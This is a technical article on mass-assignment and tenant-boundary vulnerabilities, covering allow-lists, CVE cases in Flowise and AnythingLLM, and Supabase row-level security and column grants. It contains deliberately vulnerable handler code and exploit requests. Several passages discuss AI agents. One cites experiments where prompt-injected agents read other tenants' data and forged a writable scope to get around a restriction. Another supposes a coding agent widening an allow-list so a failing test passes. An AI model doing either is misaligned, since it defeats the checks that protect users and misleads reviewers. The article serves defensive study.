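
`SignUp` contains `password`, which is not a column, and omits the `password_hash` column. Database defaults could set `role` and `credits`, but setting them in the handler lets a reviewer compare the code with the matrix line by line.

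The earlier profile handlers let Ana change `email` directly, but most applications send password resets to that address, so whoever controls the column can usually take over the account. Adobe lists `email` as a potentially vulnerable property because an attacker might switch to an address without confirming it. According to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-15602* (2026), a low-privileged user of Snipe-IT, an application for tracking equipment, could change the Super Admin's email address, trigger a password reset and take complete control. The matrix therefore lists a user's change of address as a separate operation, in which the server writes the column only after someone opens a link sent to the new address. An administrator's edit skips that step, so the server has to set `is_verified` back to false, because the old value referred to the old address.

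Passwords need a separate operation because the server should ask for the current one first. In Concrete CMS, a content management system, the profile page passed the entire submitted form to the update function, so users could change a password without giving the existing one, according to the record for CVE-2026-8327 in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. They could also turn off a check meant to detect session hijacking by tying a session to an IP address. Few people would think of that setting as privileged, so it is better to start from the complete list of columns.

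An administrator's form shouldn't necessarily include `credits` either. If the form sends a new balance, it can undo any spending that happened while the page was open. An operation that adds or subtracts an amount avoids this and can record who made the change.

The matrix is worth keeping in the project's repository. Liu and colleagues observed that applications rarely document their intended policy, and the matrix documents the part that matters here with little effort. *V8*, the authorization chapter of OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, calls for written authorization rules so that teams can apply them consistently and auditors can check them.

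### An invitation that created an administrator

Sign-up handlers need the same care as profile pages, even though the caller has no account yet. AnythingLLM is an open-source application for chatting with documents through a language model. A user can invite someone by sending a link, and the recipient creates an account through `/api/invite/:code`. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-0404 Detail* (2024), an attacker with an invitation link could intercept the account-creation request, add a `role` property with the value `admin`, and receive an administrator's account. The server had no allow-list or deny-list for the submitted properties.

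OSV's *CVE-2024-0404* (2024) gives the flaw a severity of 9.1 out of 10 and lists version 1.0.0 as the fix. The score assumes that the attacker needs no existing privileges. That is technically right, though the attacker does need a valid invitation. (AnythingLLM works with language models, but neither record attributes the faulty code to one.)

In the matrix, the server sets `role` at sign-up. An invitation can still grant a higher role if the sender has the authority to grant it. The server should then store the role with the invitation and copy it from there when the recipient signs up, ignoring any role in the recipient's request. It should handle `org_id` the same way.

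The matrix may also need more than two ranks of caller. CVE-2024-3283, another AnythingLLM vulnerability listed in GCVE's *Improperly Controlled Modification of Dynamically-Determined Object Attributes*, let managers make themselves administrators through mass assignment. An application with both managers and administrators needs a column for each, and probably a limit on which roles a manager may grant.

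### Why deny-lists fail when the table grows

A deny-list, or block-list, names the fields that a caller may not change and accepts all others. For Ana's self-edit, it would contain eight of the ten columns. When first written, it would have the same effect as an allow-list of `name` and `avatar_url`.

Let $C$ be the set of columns and $A$ the ones Ana may change. A complete deny-list is $D = C \setminus A$. If someone later adds a privileged column $x$, the allow-list still accepts only $A$, but the deny-list now accepts

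$$(C \cup \{x\}) \setminus D = A \cup \{x\}.$$

If $x$ is `plan`, which records whether Ana pays for the service, she can now put herself on the enterprise plan. Astral's Python linter, Ruff, has a rule against this pattern in Django forms. *django-exclude-with-model-form (DJ006)* warns that with `exclude`, users can automatically modify any field that a programmer later adds to the model.

Developers often add deny-lists to fix a specific vulnerability. MISP, a platform for sharing threat intelligence, accepted a `User.id` value in requests to edit a user, so an attacker could direct the update to another account. According to CIRCL's *GHSA-h7wj-m45x-884x* (2026), the developers fixed this by removing `User.id` from the request data before processing it. This fix does not by itself restrict other fields.

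Overwriting fields after copying the whole body has the same weakness. Flowise, a tool for building applications on language models, copied the request into a new record with `Object.assign` and then replaced some values, including the workspace, but the client could still set the record's `id`. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists this vulnerability.

Allow-lists take more work to maintain. In *Force "required" fields to be included in a ModelForm* (2019), a discussion among Django developers, one participant proposed that forms automatically include every required column, because keeping forms and models in sync is a burden on a large project. James Bennett replied that Django avoids adding fields implicitly for security reasons, and pointed to the damage that mass assignment had done.

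Bennett has the better argument, but the burden is real. A small test can reduce it by comparing the table's columns with the matrix and failing if a column has no entry. Whoever adds `plan` then has to classify it before merging the change. Google's *Field behavior documentation* similarly requires programmers to annotate every field in a request, for example as required, optional or output-only, partly to make them consider its behaviour when they first write the API. The annotations don't validate anything, so the server still needs code that enforces them.

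### Refusing an unexpected field or dropping it

When Ana adds `role` to a request to edit her own record, the server can reject the whole request, or it can save her new name and ignore `role`. In Zod, `z.strictObject` rejects input with undeclared keys, while `z.object` drops those keys. Both protect the `role` column, but the choice affects the application's other clients, its logs and its tests.

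Rejecting requests that contain disallowed fields breaks clients that send back more than they changed. A page might load Ana's complete record, let her edit the name and send back the whole record, including `"role": "member"`. A strict server rejects this harmless request. It would also reject requests from an old mobile app that still sends a field the server has since removed. For output-only fields, Google therefore says servers should discard the submitted value without returning an error.

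Google has a different rule for immutable fields, which a client may set at creation but not change. The server should ignore the field if its value matches the stored one and return an error if it differs. This rule would also suit `role` when users edit their own records. The page that returns `member` would keep working, and Ana would get an error if she sent `admin`. The handler would have to compare the request with the stored row, using a list of the fields to check.

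Silent dropping is worse for a developer who has misspelled a field or wrongly believes that the server accepts it, because they receive a success response even though the field was ignored. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, lets the client choose what happens. Its *KEP-2885* (2021) proposed a setting on each request that makes the server reject unknown fields, return a warning or ignore them. The designers made strict checking optional to stay compatible with existing clients. By default, Kubernetes (2023) rejects unknown fields sent through `kubectl`, its command-line tool, and returns warnings to controllers, the programs that manage a cluster automatically. A web application can return a similar warning by saving Ana's name and listing the ignored fields in its response. For a privileged field, though, the client's choice should affect only the message, and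 the server must always leave the column unchanged.

Refusing the request also makes attacks easier to detect. If the server returns an error that names `role`, the team can count such requests and investigate an account that sends many. If the server silently drops the field, an attack looks like an ordinary edit unless the handler logs the ignored key, which Rails does not do by default in production. However, makandra's *Rails* warns that if every unexpected field raises an exception, bots and users may trigger many of them and fill the error monitoring with noise. A structured log entry containing the account, the operation and the names of the unexpected fields is usually enough. It should omit the values, since one of them may be a password.

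Dropping unpermitted fields can hide honest mistakes in tests. In *Strong params should default to raising in test env*, a Rails developer describes how a team forgot to permit a parameter that the application needed. Rails dropped the parameter when the unit tests sent it, but fallback code made the tests pass, and nobody noticed the line in the log. The developer argues that Rails should raise an exception in tests by default, which seems right. However, a coding agent that sees a test fail because the server refused `role` may add `role` to the schema to make the test pass, which would let callers set it, so a person should review any change to an allow-list.

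For an application whose only client is its own web page, the simplest policy is to reject any request with unexpected fields in every environment, and the team can fix the page if it sends extra fields. A public API whose clients the team does not control should probably reject these requests in development and test, but drop and log the unexpected fields in production.

### Lists that exist and are still wrong

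The API gateway Doorman included `role` in its input schema for updating users. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-30269 Detail*, the server did not check for the `manage_users` permission when people updated their own accounts, so any logged-in user could take a privileged role other than administrator. Skipping that check makes sense for a field such as a name, but Doorman skipped it for the whole schema, including `role`, which only users with that permission should set.

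This mistake is easy to make when an administrator's form and a profile page share a schema. In an example from Adobe's documentation, the personal information page and a REST endpoint both use the `UserInterface` class. The framework accepts only the properties in that class, but a module has added `is_admin` to it, so users can again make themselves administrators. Adobe's solution is to create a second class for administrators, with its own endpoint and a required permission. An extension can then add a sensitive property to the administrator's class without exposing it on the profile page. A coding agent asked to build an administrator's page may well reuse the existing update schema, because avoiding duplication is normally good practice. Two short schemas are safer here, even though both contain `name`.

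Some teams keep the shared schema and add a condition to the handler that rejects `role` unless the caller is an administrator. This works until the schema gains another privileged field, because the condition is a deny-list inside the allow-list and someone has to remember to extend it.

The server has to check whether a caller may write a field, even when the form hides it. Craft CMS, another content management system, left the author field out of the form for users who weren't allowed to assign authorship. According to GCVE, the server still accepted `authorId` from them, so they could attribute a new entry to an administrator.

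A caller may not be authorized to write a field even if its value passes validation, including when the validation rule queries the database. A rule that looks up `org_id` can confirm that the organisation exists, but not that Ana may move her account into it.

An allow-list may also stop one level too early, as `permit(preferences: {})` can in Rails. Suppose the matrix marks a JSON column called `settings` as user-supplied, and the column holds both a colour theme and an upload limit. Ana sends:

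```json
{"name": "Ana", "settings": {"theme": "dark", "upload_limit_mb": 50000}}
```

Both top-level names are on the list. If the schema declares `settings` as `z.any()`, it accepts the upload limit along with the theme. Making the outer object strict does not help, because the restriction applies only to that object's own keys. Google likewise treats the annotations on a nested object as independent of those on its parent. The matrix therefore needs separate rows for `settings.theme` and `settings.upload_limit_mb`. Moving the limit into its own database column is often simpler.

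A correct list can become wrong even if the table doesn't change. Suppose the administrator's form lets support staff correct `email`, and the company then adds a feature that admits anyone with an `@acme.com` address to Acme's workspace. Support staff can now give an account access to Acme's data by changing its email address. The test for unclassified columns would still pass, because `email` is already classified in the matrix.

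## Owner and tenant identifiers taken from the request body

Omitting `role` from the allow-list protects that column without breaking Ana's profile page, which never needs to send it. Tenant identifiers are harder to protect because requests often need to include them. Suppose Ana belongs to two workspaces, Acme and Birch, in a project-management application where each workspace is a tenant. The form for a new project has a menu of her workspaces, so an ordinary request contains `{"name": "Q3 plan", "workspace_id": "acme"}`.

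`workspace_id` belongs on the allow-list because Ana can have two workspaces open at once. She might open Acme in one browser tab and then Birch in another. If the server ignored the field and used the workspace she opened last, a project she saved from the Acme tab would end up in Birch. The allow-list controls only the field's name, so the server must also check whether Ana may use the value. She could send `cobalt`, the identifier of a company she has no connection with. The same problem arises with `owner_id` when a manager can assign tasks to colleagues.

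### Three attacks across the tenant boundary

The simplest attack creates a record inside another tenant.

```js
app.post("/api/projects", requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  const { name, workspace_id } = req.body;
  const project = await prisma.project.create({ data: { name, workspace_id } });
  res.status(201).json(project);
});
```

Ana changes `acme` to `cobalt`, and her project appears in Cobalt's list. The damage depends on what the application does with such records. An unwanted project is a nuisance, but a webhook created the same way could send Cobalt's data to an outside address.

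Strictly speaking, this handler does not contain mass assignment, because the programmer chose both columns. Replacing the two named fields with `data: req.body` would make it mass assignment, but the vulnerability would be the same. A scanner that looks only for unfiltered request bodies would flag only the second version.

Ana can also use an update to move one of her own records into another tenant. In the next handler, `req.user.workspaceIds` contains the workspaces the server has looked up for her.

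```js
await prisma.project.update({
  where: { id: req.params.id, workspace_id: { in: req.user.workspaceIds } },
  data: req.body,
});
```

The `where` clause is a tenant filter, and a reviewer who is looking for one will be satisfied. If Ana adds `"workspace_id": "cobalt"` to the body, the call amounts to this SQL:

```sql
UPDATE projects
SET    workspace_id = 'cobalt'                              -- from the request
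WHERE  id = 'p17' AND workspace_id IN ('acme', 'birch');    -- from the server
```

The database checks the `WHERE` clause against the row as it was before the update. Project `p17` belongs to Acme at that point, so the condition holds and the database writes `cobalt`. The filter limits which rows Ana can change, but not the values she can put in them. It does stop her from moving Cobalt's projects into Acme, because those rows fail the condition.

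An Acme user who gives a project to Cobalt can harm both companies. Cobalt's staff may trust and run whatever appears in their workspace, and Acme loses a project that its other members were using.

The third attack overwrites another tenant's record through an operation that is supposed to create a new record. It depends on upserts, which update a row if its identifier already exists and insert a new row otherwise. The `save` method in TypeORM, a TypeScript ORM, works this way.

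```ts
const project = repo.create({ ...req.body, workspace_id: workspaceId });
await repo.save(project);
```

In this example, the server has already verified `workspaceId`, and its value is `acme`. Ana sends `{"id": "<a Cobalt project>", "name": "Mine"}`. TypeORM finds the row, changes its name and sets its workspace to the verified value, which transfers the project from Cobalt to Ana's workspace, Acme. TypeORM skips properties that the object lacks, so the other columns keep Cobalt's data, which Ana can now read.

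OSV's *GHSA-3prp-9gf7-4rxx* (2026) describes this flaw in Flowise, the language-model application builder discussed earlier. Its endpoint for creating document stores passed the client's `id` to `save`, so a request to create a store could update one in another workspace. Django's `save`, Spring Data's `save` and SQLAlchemy's `merge` can also update an existing row when the object carries that row's key. The attacker needs a valid identifier, and Flowise's are long random UUIDs that are impractical to guess, but applications often reveal identifiers in other responses. For this reason, *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 100 bug-bounty disclosures, advises developers to treat every identifier format as potentially enumerable.

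### The Flowise template advisory

On 14 May 2026, GitHub published advisory GHSA-728H-4MWJ-F2P4, filed under MITRE's CWE-915. It concerns Flowise's custom templates, which are reusable workflows that belong to a workspace. The service built an empty `CustomTemplate` object and filled it from the request:

```ts
Object.assign(newTemplate, body)
```

Clients could therefore supply `id`, `workspaceId`, `createdDate` and `updatedDate` in the request body, and the server replaced only some of them. It replaced `workspaceId` but kept the client's `id` when creating a template, and replaced `id` but kept the client's `workspaceId` when updating one.

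The advisory describes the attack on updates. A member of workspace A creates a template, notes its identifier, and sends a `PUT` request to update the template with workspace B's identifier in the body. The server accepts the request as an ordinary edit by a member of A and saves the row. Members of B can now see, change and use the template, while A loses access to it. Nothing unusual appears in A's audit trail. The attacker needs permission to edit the template, but can easily find B's identifier because Flowise's API returns workspace identifiers in many responses.

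The advisory is less specific about what a client-supplied `id` does when someone creates a template. If template creation also calls TypeORM's `save`, the result would be the same takeover as with document stores.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-46476* (2026) rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10. As of 8 June, an assessment in the same record by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none". According to the advisory, the flaw was verified by inspecting the source code, and the update address is given only as `/api/v1/customtemplates/<id>` "or equivalent endpoint". The cause is therefore well documented, but the advisory is weaker evidence of how the attack would work on a live server.

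Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.1.2 by copying only named fields. The advisory also recommends regression tests for both operations that send each of the four server-controlled fields and confirm that the stored columns do not change.

Flowise had already made the same repair to document stores in version 3.1.0, but templates and several other kinds of record remained vulnerable through 3.1.1. A parallel advisory covers assistants, whose system prompts and tool lists would become visible to the destination workspace. OSV's *CVE-2026-46477* covers datasets, OSV's *GHSA-7j65-65cr-6644* (2026) covers dataset rows, and OSV's *GHSA-wxrr-jp8m-qq7f* (2026) covers evaluators. OSV's *CVE-2026-42863* (2026) describes an endpoint for updating chatflows that accepted `isPublic` and `deployed` as well as `workspaceId`.

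The template advisory and its CVE record don't show whether a person or a language model wrote the faulty line. The case is evidence of what the defect does in a real multi-tenant product, but not of how often models produce it.

### Repairs, in order of preference

The repairs work best in combination, because most of them leave at least one attack open.

| Repair | Creating in another tenant | Moving one's own record | Overwriting by `id` |
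|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant from the session | Prevented | Prevented if updates ignore the body's value | Still possible |
| Membership check on the submitted workspace | Prevented | Prevented if updates make the check too | Still possible |
| Tenant column immutable on update | Still possible | Prevented | The record stays in its tenant, but other columns can change |
| Insert-only creation with a generated `id` | Still possible | Still possible | Prevented |
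| Database rule on both the old and the new row | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

If each user belongs to one workspace, the server should take the tenant from the login session, and the input schema should omit the tenant field. More generally, *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* recommends deriving ownership from the session on every request and never reading it from the body or a query parameter.

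```js
const { name } = req.body;
await prisma.project.create({
  data: { name, workspace_id: req.user.workspace_id },
});
```

Taking the tenant from `req.user.workspace_id` is safe only if users can't change the value it comes from. If the login code reads it from the `users` table and the profile handler lets Ana edit that column, she can change her tenant and every other handler will accept it. A header such as `X-Workspace-Id` is no safer than the body, because the client writes both. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) derive a caller's tenants only from claims in a signed token and have the proxy in front of the application strip any identity headers the client sent.

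If the user chooses among several workspaces, the server has to check the choice against its own membership records.

```js
const { name, workspace_id } = NewProject.parse(req.body);
const member = await prisma.membership.findFirst({
  where: { user_id: req.user.id, workspace_id },
});
if (!member || member.role === "viewer") return res.sendStatus(403);
await prisma.project.create({ data: { name, workspace_id } });
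```

The second half of the condition is needed because some members may lack permission to create projects. The handler must also check the same value that it writes. Suppose the address is `/workspaces/acme/projects` and shared code confirms that Ana belongs to Acme. If the handler then saves `{ workspace_id: req.params.workspace, ...req.body }`, a `workspace_id` of `cobalt` in the body replaces the verified value. For an `owner_id`, the handler must check that the new owner belongs to the record's workspace and that the caller has permission to assign records to other people.

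Baig and colleagues argue that a membership check is not enough when the client is a language-model agent. The check accepts any tenant the user may access, which is reasonable for a browser whose code determines what it sends. But an agent chooses the tenant after reading emails, documents and other text that an outsider may have written. If the agent follows that text as if it were an instruction from its user, which is called prompt injection, the outsider can reach every tenant the user may access instead of only the one the user was working in.

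In one experiment, a tool that validated its tenant parameter correctly still served all 26 attempts to read outside the intended tenant. With the parameter removed, agents could not specify another tenant through the tool, but in 12 of 56 trials they got around this by forging the scope, which the test had stored where they could write to it. These were reads, but the argument also applies to writes. An application that expects agents as clients should limit each credential to one workspace.

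For updates, the best default is to make the tenant column immutable. A membership check on the destination would stop Ana from moving Acme's project to Cobalt, but she could still move it to Birch, where she is a member, even though Birch might be Acme's competitor. Leaving `workspace_id` out of the update schema prevents this. TypeORM's `update: false` column option and Rails' `attr_readonly` add a second safeguard in the data model. Applications that let users transfer records need a separate operation that checks that the user is allowed to remove the record from one workspace and add it to the other.

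Creation needs a similar rule for the primary key. The input schema should omit `id`, and the handler should call an insert operation instead of one that can also update an existing row. Some applications let the client generate identifiers so that people can work offline. In those applications, a plain insert that reuses Cobalt's identifier fails with a duplicate-key error and leaves Cobalt's row unchanged.

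The database can enforce some of these rules even if a handler omits them. Suppose tasks belong to projects and a request to create a task includes `project_id`. The server may set the task's workspace to Acme correctly while Ana attaches the task to one of Cobalt's projects. An ordinary foreign key only confirms that the project exists. A composite foreign key also confirms that both records have the same tenant:

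```sql
ALTER TABLE projects ADD UNIQUE (workspace_id, id);
ALTER TABLE tasks ADD FOREIGN KEY (workspace_id, project_id)
  REFERENCES projects (workspace_id, id);
```

Both columns in `tasks` should be `NOT NULL`, because PostgreSQL by default skips the check if either is null. The constraint compares two records without checking who the caller is, so if Ana controls both values, she can set both to Cobalt's and pass the check.

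Row-level security (RLS), PostgreSQL's system of rules for which rows a user may read or write, can compare the row with the caller's workspace.

```sql
ALTER TABLE projects ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY one_workspace ON projects
  USING      (workspace_id = current_setting('app.workspace_id'))
  WITH CHECK (workspace_id = current_setting('app.workspace_id'));
```

PostgreSQL applies `USING` to the existing row and `WITH CHECK` to the resulting row, so `WITH CHECK` rejects Ana's move to Cobalt. The policy also stops the save-or-insert attack. It hides Cobalt's row from TypeORM's lookup, so TypeORM tries to insert a new row and gets a duplicate-key error. The server has to set `app.workspace_id` from a verified value within each transaction, because pooled connections serve many users. It should also connect as a role that doesn't own the table, because PostgreSQL exempts owners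 from these policies by default. Supabase applications depend on such policies even more, because the browser calls the database directly.

Some teams can't change their database, so they put the tenant filter in one shared application module. Baig and colleagues compare what happens when code bypasses each approach. In their database design, a query that bypasses the restricted views returns an error, while a query that bypasses the application module can return every tenant's rows. A shared module is still much better than a separate filter in each handler, because every handler and table is another place to forget one. But if the module only adds a filter to the lookup, the value being written is still unprotected, as in Ana's update.

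### Tracing where each value came from

A reviewer can catch all three attacks by checking where each value in a database call came from. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents FLINT, a tool that automates this review to find broken access control in source code. A language model first lists the database accesses in each endpoint and cites the lines it identifies as restricting them. A conventional program then verifies those claims, and FLINT clears an access only if the program has verified a check that restricts it.

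The verification uses origin tracing, which follows each value back through assignments and function calls to one of four sources: the caller's verified identity, client-controlled data, a stored row, or a constant. In Ana's update handler, `req.user.workspaceIds` comes from the caller's verified identity, while `req.params.id` and `req.body.workspace_id` come from client-controlled data. A FLINT rule reports any owner reference written from client data, so it reports the `workspace_id` in the body despite the tenant filter.

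How a statement uses a value matters as well as where the value came from. FLINT counts the caller's identity as a restriction only if it helps select the row, not if the statement merely writes it. The save-or-insert attack works because the client's `id` alone selects the row, even though the call includes the caller's verified workspace.

Yang and colleagues' main example shows why stored rows need their own category. A business-intelligence platform checked whether a user could delete a personal access token, but it built the record for that check from the caller's organisation, the caller's user number and the token identifier in the request. None of these values came from the stored token, so the record always described the token as the caller's. Any user who learned another person's token identifier could delete that token, even in a different tenant. FLINT's language model cited this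 check as a defence, and the verifier rejected it.

FLINT found 112 previously unknown, exploitable vulnerabilities in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications. Only one was an owner reference written from the request, while 82 involved reading data. This is poor evidence that the defect is rare, because FLINT checks only the accesses that the model lists. The FLINT paper gives references written by mass assignment as an example of what this can miss, and FLINT did miss one in a set of already confirmed vulnerabilities.

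FLINT was also tested on 69 endpoints before and after a public security fix. The table gives averages across repositories, and its last column counts pairs in which the method flagged the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. All four methods used the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Method | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
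| Model given the same code and asked for flaws | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |

The two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which could read the whole repository, were better than FLINT at telling the versions apart. FLINT cost at most about a quarter as much as Claude Code. On a separate set of 41 vulnerable endpoints, FLINT identified the access that the exploit abused in 28 cases, compared with 21 for Claude Code and 23 for Codex. FLINT's developers ran it on these datasets while building it, so its results on unfamiliar code may be worse.

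FLINT's reports also need sorting. On five whole applications, it reported a definite finding in 385 of 786 handlers (49%). The paper's manual review of the 24 entries in the highest-confidence category found eight that were real or plausible, seven that were low-impact and nine that were not findings. For reviewing a few multi-tenant handlers, a coding agent with repository access is probably the better choice, and its prompt can include FLINT's question about where every written identifier comes from.

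### How models write multi-tenant handlers

No published study appears to measure how often language models write handlers that accept another tenant's identifier. FLINT chose applications for their popularity and did not study whether a model had written the code. Research on generated applications covers related skills, but its headline results are too broad to isolate this mistake.

*SaaSBench* (2026) tests coding agents on building complete business applications, including their permission logic. Claude Code scored 11.64% on average and OpenHands, an open-source agent, scored 9.26%. These scores also depend on planning, data modelling and deployment, so a low score doesn't mean that an application leaked data between tenants. *BackendForge* (2026) is more relevant because its tasks come from real backend applications and test access control and relationships between records. However,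 it gives the agent a written specification of the required behaviour, while a user who asks for "a form to create projects" will rarely mention that people may create projects only in their own workspaces.

The best evidence from deployed software is *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), which audited 200 public applications built almost entirely with Claude Code or Lovable, a platform that generates applications from descriptions. Of the 1,186 vulnerabilities it confirmed, 339 were broken access control, and these affected 64% of the applications. The share involving tenant identifiers is unknown. Across all vulnerabilities, the most common cause was a security requirement the user's request had not stated (658 cases).

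Deng and colleagues attribute another 110 vulnerabilities to protections that an agent applied in one part of the code but not in others that needed them. In one application, the agent added an API-key check to a new group of endpoints but left 11 older handlers unprotected. Flowise's repair history shows a similar gap, whether or not an agent wrote the code.

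## User-writable role and admin columns in Supabase and Firebase apps

Many generated applications have no request handler to review because the browser directly calls a backend as a service, which is a hosted database and login system. Supabase offers one built on PostgreSQL, and Google's Firebase offers one built on Firestore, a document database. AI tools help create more than 60% of new Supabase databases, according to figures from the security company UpGuard reported by Clubic.

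In a Supabase version of Ana's application, the profile page updates the database itself:

```js
await supabase
  .from("profiles")
  .update({ name: "Ana" })
  .eq("id", user.id);
```

The Supabase library turns this call into an HTTP request:

```http
PATCH /rest/v1/profiles?id=eq.<Ana's id>
apikey: <the project's publishable key>
Authorization: Bearer <Ana's login token>

{"name": "Ana"}
```

Supabase generates its Data API from the tables. The API converts the request into an SQL `UPDATE` and uses the keys in the body as column names, so request binding happens in Supabase's code instead of the application's. The page's code lists only `name`, but it runs in Ana's browser, so she can replace the body with `{"role": "admin"}`. The publishable key doesn't stop her, because every visitor downloads it with the page, so only the database can reject the change.

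Supabase's *Row Level Security* describes two checks that PostgreSQL makes. Grants determine whether a database role may perform an operation on a table, and policies determine which rows the operation may affect. Supabase runs requests from signed-out visitors under a database role called `anon` and requests from signed-in users under `authenticated`, so Ana and her application's administrator share a database role. Only the application's own `role` column distinguishes them, and PostgreSQL treats that column as ordinary data.

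### A policy that protects the row but not its columns

An agent asked to "let users update their own profile" might write this:

```sql
create table public.profiles (
  id uuid primary key references auth.users,
  name text,
  avatar_url text,
  role text not null default 'member'
);
alter table public.profiles enable row level security;
grant select, insert, update on table public.profiles to authenticated;

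create policy "Users can view their own profile"
on public.profiles for select to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = id );

create policy "Users can update their own profile"
on public.profiles for update to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = id )         -- the row before the update
with check ( (select auth.uid()) = id );   -- the row after the update
```

`auth.uid()` returns the signed-in user's identifier, which comes from the login token. The update policy has the same form as the one in Supabase's documentation, and a reviewer looking for a missing access rule will not find one. When Ana sends `{"role": "admin"}`, PostgreSQL takes these steps:

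1. It checks the grant. `authenticated` may update `profiles`, and the grant names no columns, so it covers all of them.
2. It applies `USING` to the existing row. The `id` is Ana's, so she may update the row.
3. It applies `WITH CHECK` to the new version of the row. The `id` is still Ana's, so the new version passes.
4. It saves the row with `role` set to `admin`.

A policy like this one lets the owner of a row update every column in it, as Supabase's *Column Level Security* points out. Policies on other tables often look up `profiles.role` to decide who may read invoices or delete accounts, so a single update can give Ana all of those powers.

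Adding a missing `WITH CHECK` would not help here, although it is common advice. If an update policy has none, PostgreSQL applies the `USING` expression to the new row as well. The check prevents Ana from assigning her row to somebody else, and it can also prevent her from moving the row to a tenant she doesn't belong to if the condition includes a membership check.

`WITH CHECK` can also restrict a column's values. In an example from PostgreSQL's documentation, users may update their own records but may choose only certain login shells. Adding `and role = 'member'` to Ana's policy would stop her from promoting herself. It would also stop administrators from editing their own names, because their rows would still contain `admin`. The policy needs to check that the role has not changed, but `WITH CHECK` cannot refer to the old row. A subquery could look up the stored role, but a policy that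 reads its own table can cause an infinite-recursion error.

Adding a stricter policy beside the existing one has no effect unless the new policy includes the words `as restrictive`. PostgreSQL combines ordinary policies for the same operation with "or", so Ana needs to satisfy only the looser one.

A fix needs to cover `INSERT` as well as `UPDATE`. Projects often let users create their own profile row under a policy that checks only the `id`. If Ana has no row yet, she can insert one that already contains `"role": "admin"`. If she has a row and the application lets her delete it, as Supabase's example does, she can delete it and insert a new one with the admin role.

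### Roles copied from sign-up data

Supabase stores login accounts in a table called `auth.users`, which the browser cannot query. Supabase's *Advisors* recommends a trigger on that table as one way to give the application the user data it needs. A trigger is a function that the database runs whenever a row changes. This one creates a profile for each new account:

```sql
create schema if not exists private;

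create function private.handle_new_user() returns trigger
language plpgsql security definer set search_path = ''
as $$
begin
  insert into public.profiles (id, name, role)
  values (
    new.id,
    new.raw_user_meta_data ->> 'name',
    coalesce(new.raw_user_meta_data ->> 'role', 'member')   -- unsafe
  );
  return new;
end;
$$;

create trigger on_auth_user_created
after insert on auth.users
for each row execute function private.handle_new_user();
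```

`raw_user_meta_data` contains whatever the browser sent at sign-up. The form sends a name, but Ana can call the same function from the browser's console with more:

```js
await supabase.auth.signUp({
  email, password,
  options: { data: { name: "Ana", role: "admin" } },
});
```

The `coalesce` call uses `member` only if the metadata has no role, so Ana's `admin` goes into the table. Because the function is `security definer`, it runs with its owner's privileges, which on Supabase bypass row-level security, so Ana's role would reach the table even if every policy and grant on `profiles` were correct.

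Replacing the `coalesce` call with the constant `'member'` fixes this. Some applications need to let users choose a role at sign-up, such as student or teacher. The trigger can then store `teacher` if the metadata contains exactly that word and `student` otherwise, which rules out `admin`. But if teachers can see other people's grades, someone has to approve the choice.

A similar problem occurs when a policy reads a role from metadata that users can edit. Supabase copies two sets of metadata into each user's login token. Users can change `user_metadata` at any time, while only a server can change `app_metadata`. A policy that tests whether `auth.jwt() -> 'user_metadata' ->> 'role'` equals `admin` lets users make themselves admins, even if no table in the application has a writable role column.

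### Repairs in SQL and their costs

For roles, Supabase recommends a separate table that users cannot write to.

```sql
create table public.user_roles (
  user_id uuid primary key references auth.users on delete cascade,
  role text not null check (role in ('member', 'admin'))
);
alter table public.user_roles enable row level security;
revoke all on table public.user_roles from anon, authenticated;
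grant select on table public.user_roles to authenticated;
grant select, insert, update, delete on table public.user_roles to service_role;

create policy "Users can read their own role"
on public.user_roles for select to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = user_id );

create function private.is_admin() returns boolean
language sql stable security definer set search_path = ''
as $$
  select exists (
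    select 1 from public.user_roles
    where user_id = (select auth.uid()) and role = 'admin'
  )
$$;
revoke execute on function private.is_admin() from public;
grant usage on schema private to authenticated;
grant execute on function private.is_admin() to authenticated;
```

`service_role` is the database role for the application's own servers. Policies on other tables can use `(select private.is_admin())`. The `select` lets PostgreSQL evaluate the function once per statement instead of once per row. `is_admin()` belongs in a schema that the Data API does not expose, because browsers can call functions in exposed schemas.

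The main drawback is the migration. Every policy that reads `profiles.role` has to change, and the old column has to be dropped, because any policy missed in the migration would still use a value that Ana can edit. The separate table also doesn't protect other privileged columns in `profiles`, such as `credits` or `plan`.

Column privileges protect all of those columns at once. They are PostgreSQL's closest equivalent to an allow-list:

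```sql
revoke insert, update on table public.profiles from anon, authenticated;
grant insert (id, name, avatar_url) on table public.profiles to authenticated;
grant update (name, avatar_url) on table public.profiles to authenticated;
```

If someone later adds a `plan` column, users cannot write to it until a migration grants the privilege. If a request includes `role`, the whole request fails with error 42501, so a page that sends back the complete record will stop working. The restriction also applies to administrators, who share the `authenticated` database role, so their page has to change users' roles another way.

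The order of the statements matters. This shorter version looks right but has no effect on a table with an ordinary table-wide grant:

```sql
revoke update (role) on table public.profiles from authenticated;
```

Supabase's page on column privileges explains that revoking a column-level privilege leaves the table-level one in force, but its sample migration revokes only `update (title)` on a new table. On a project that still grants privileges automatically, users could still change the title. The sample also creates a policy without enabling row-level security, and PostgreSQL ignores a table's policies until row-level security is enabled. As printed, the migration doesn't run, because it lacks a comma between two columns and its policy compares a `uuid` with text. An agent that copies it will probably fix those two errors, since PostgreSQL reports them, but nothing will alert it to the ineffective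 revoke or the disabled row-level security.

Supabase advises most users against column privileges, partly because `select *` fails for a restricted role. That failure occurs when the role lacks permission to read a column, and the statements above don't restrict reading. A list of writable columns is easier to review than the alternatives for a table like the one in the earlier matrix, where Ana may edit only two of ten columns.

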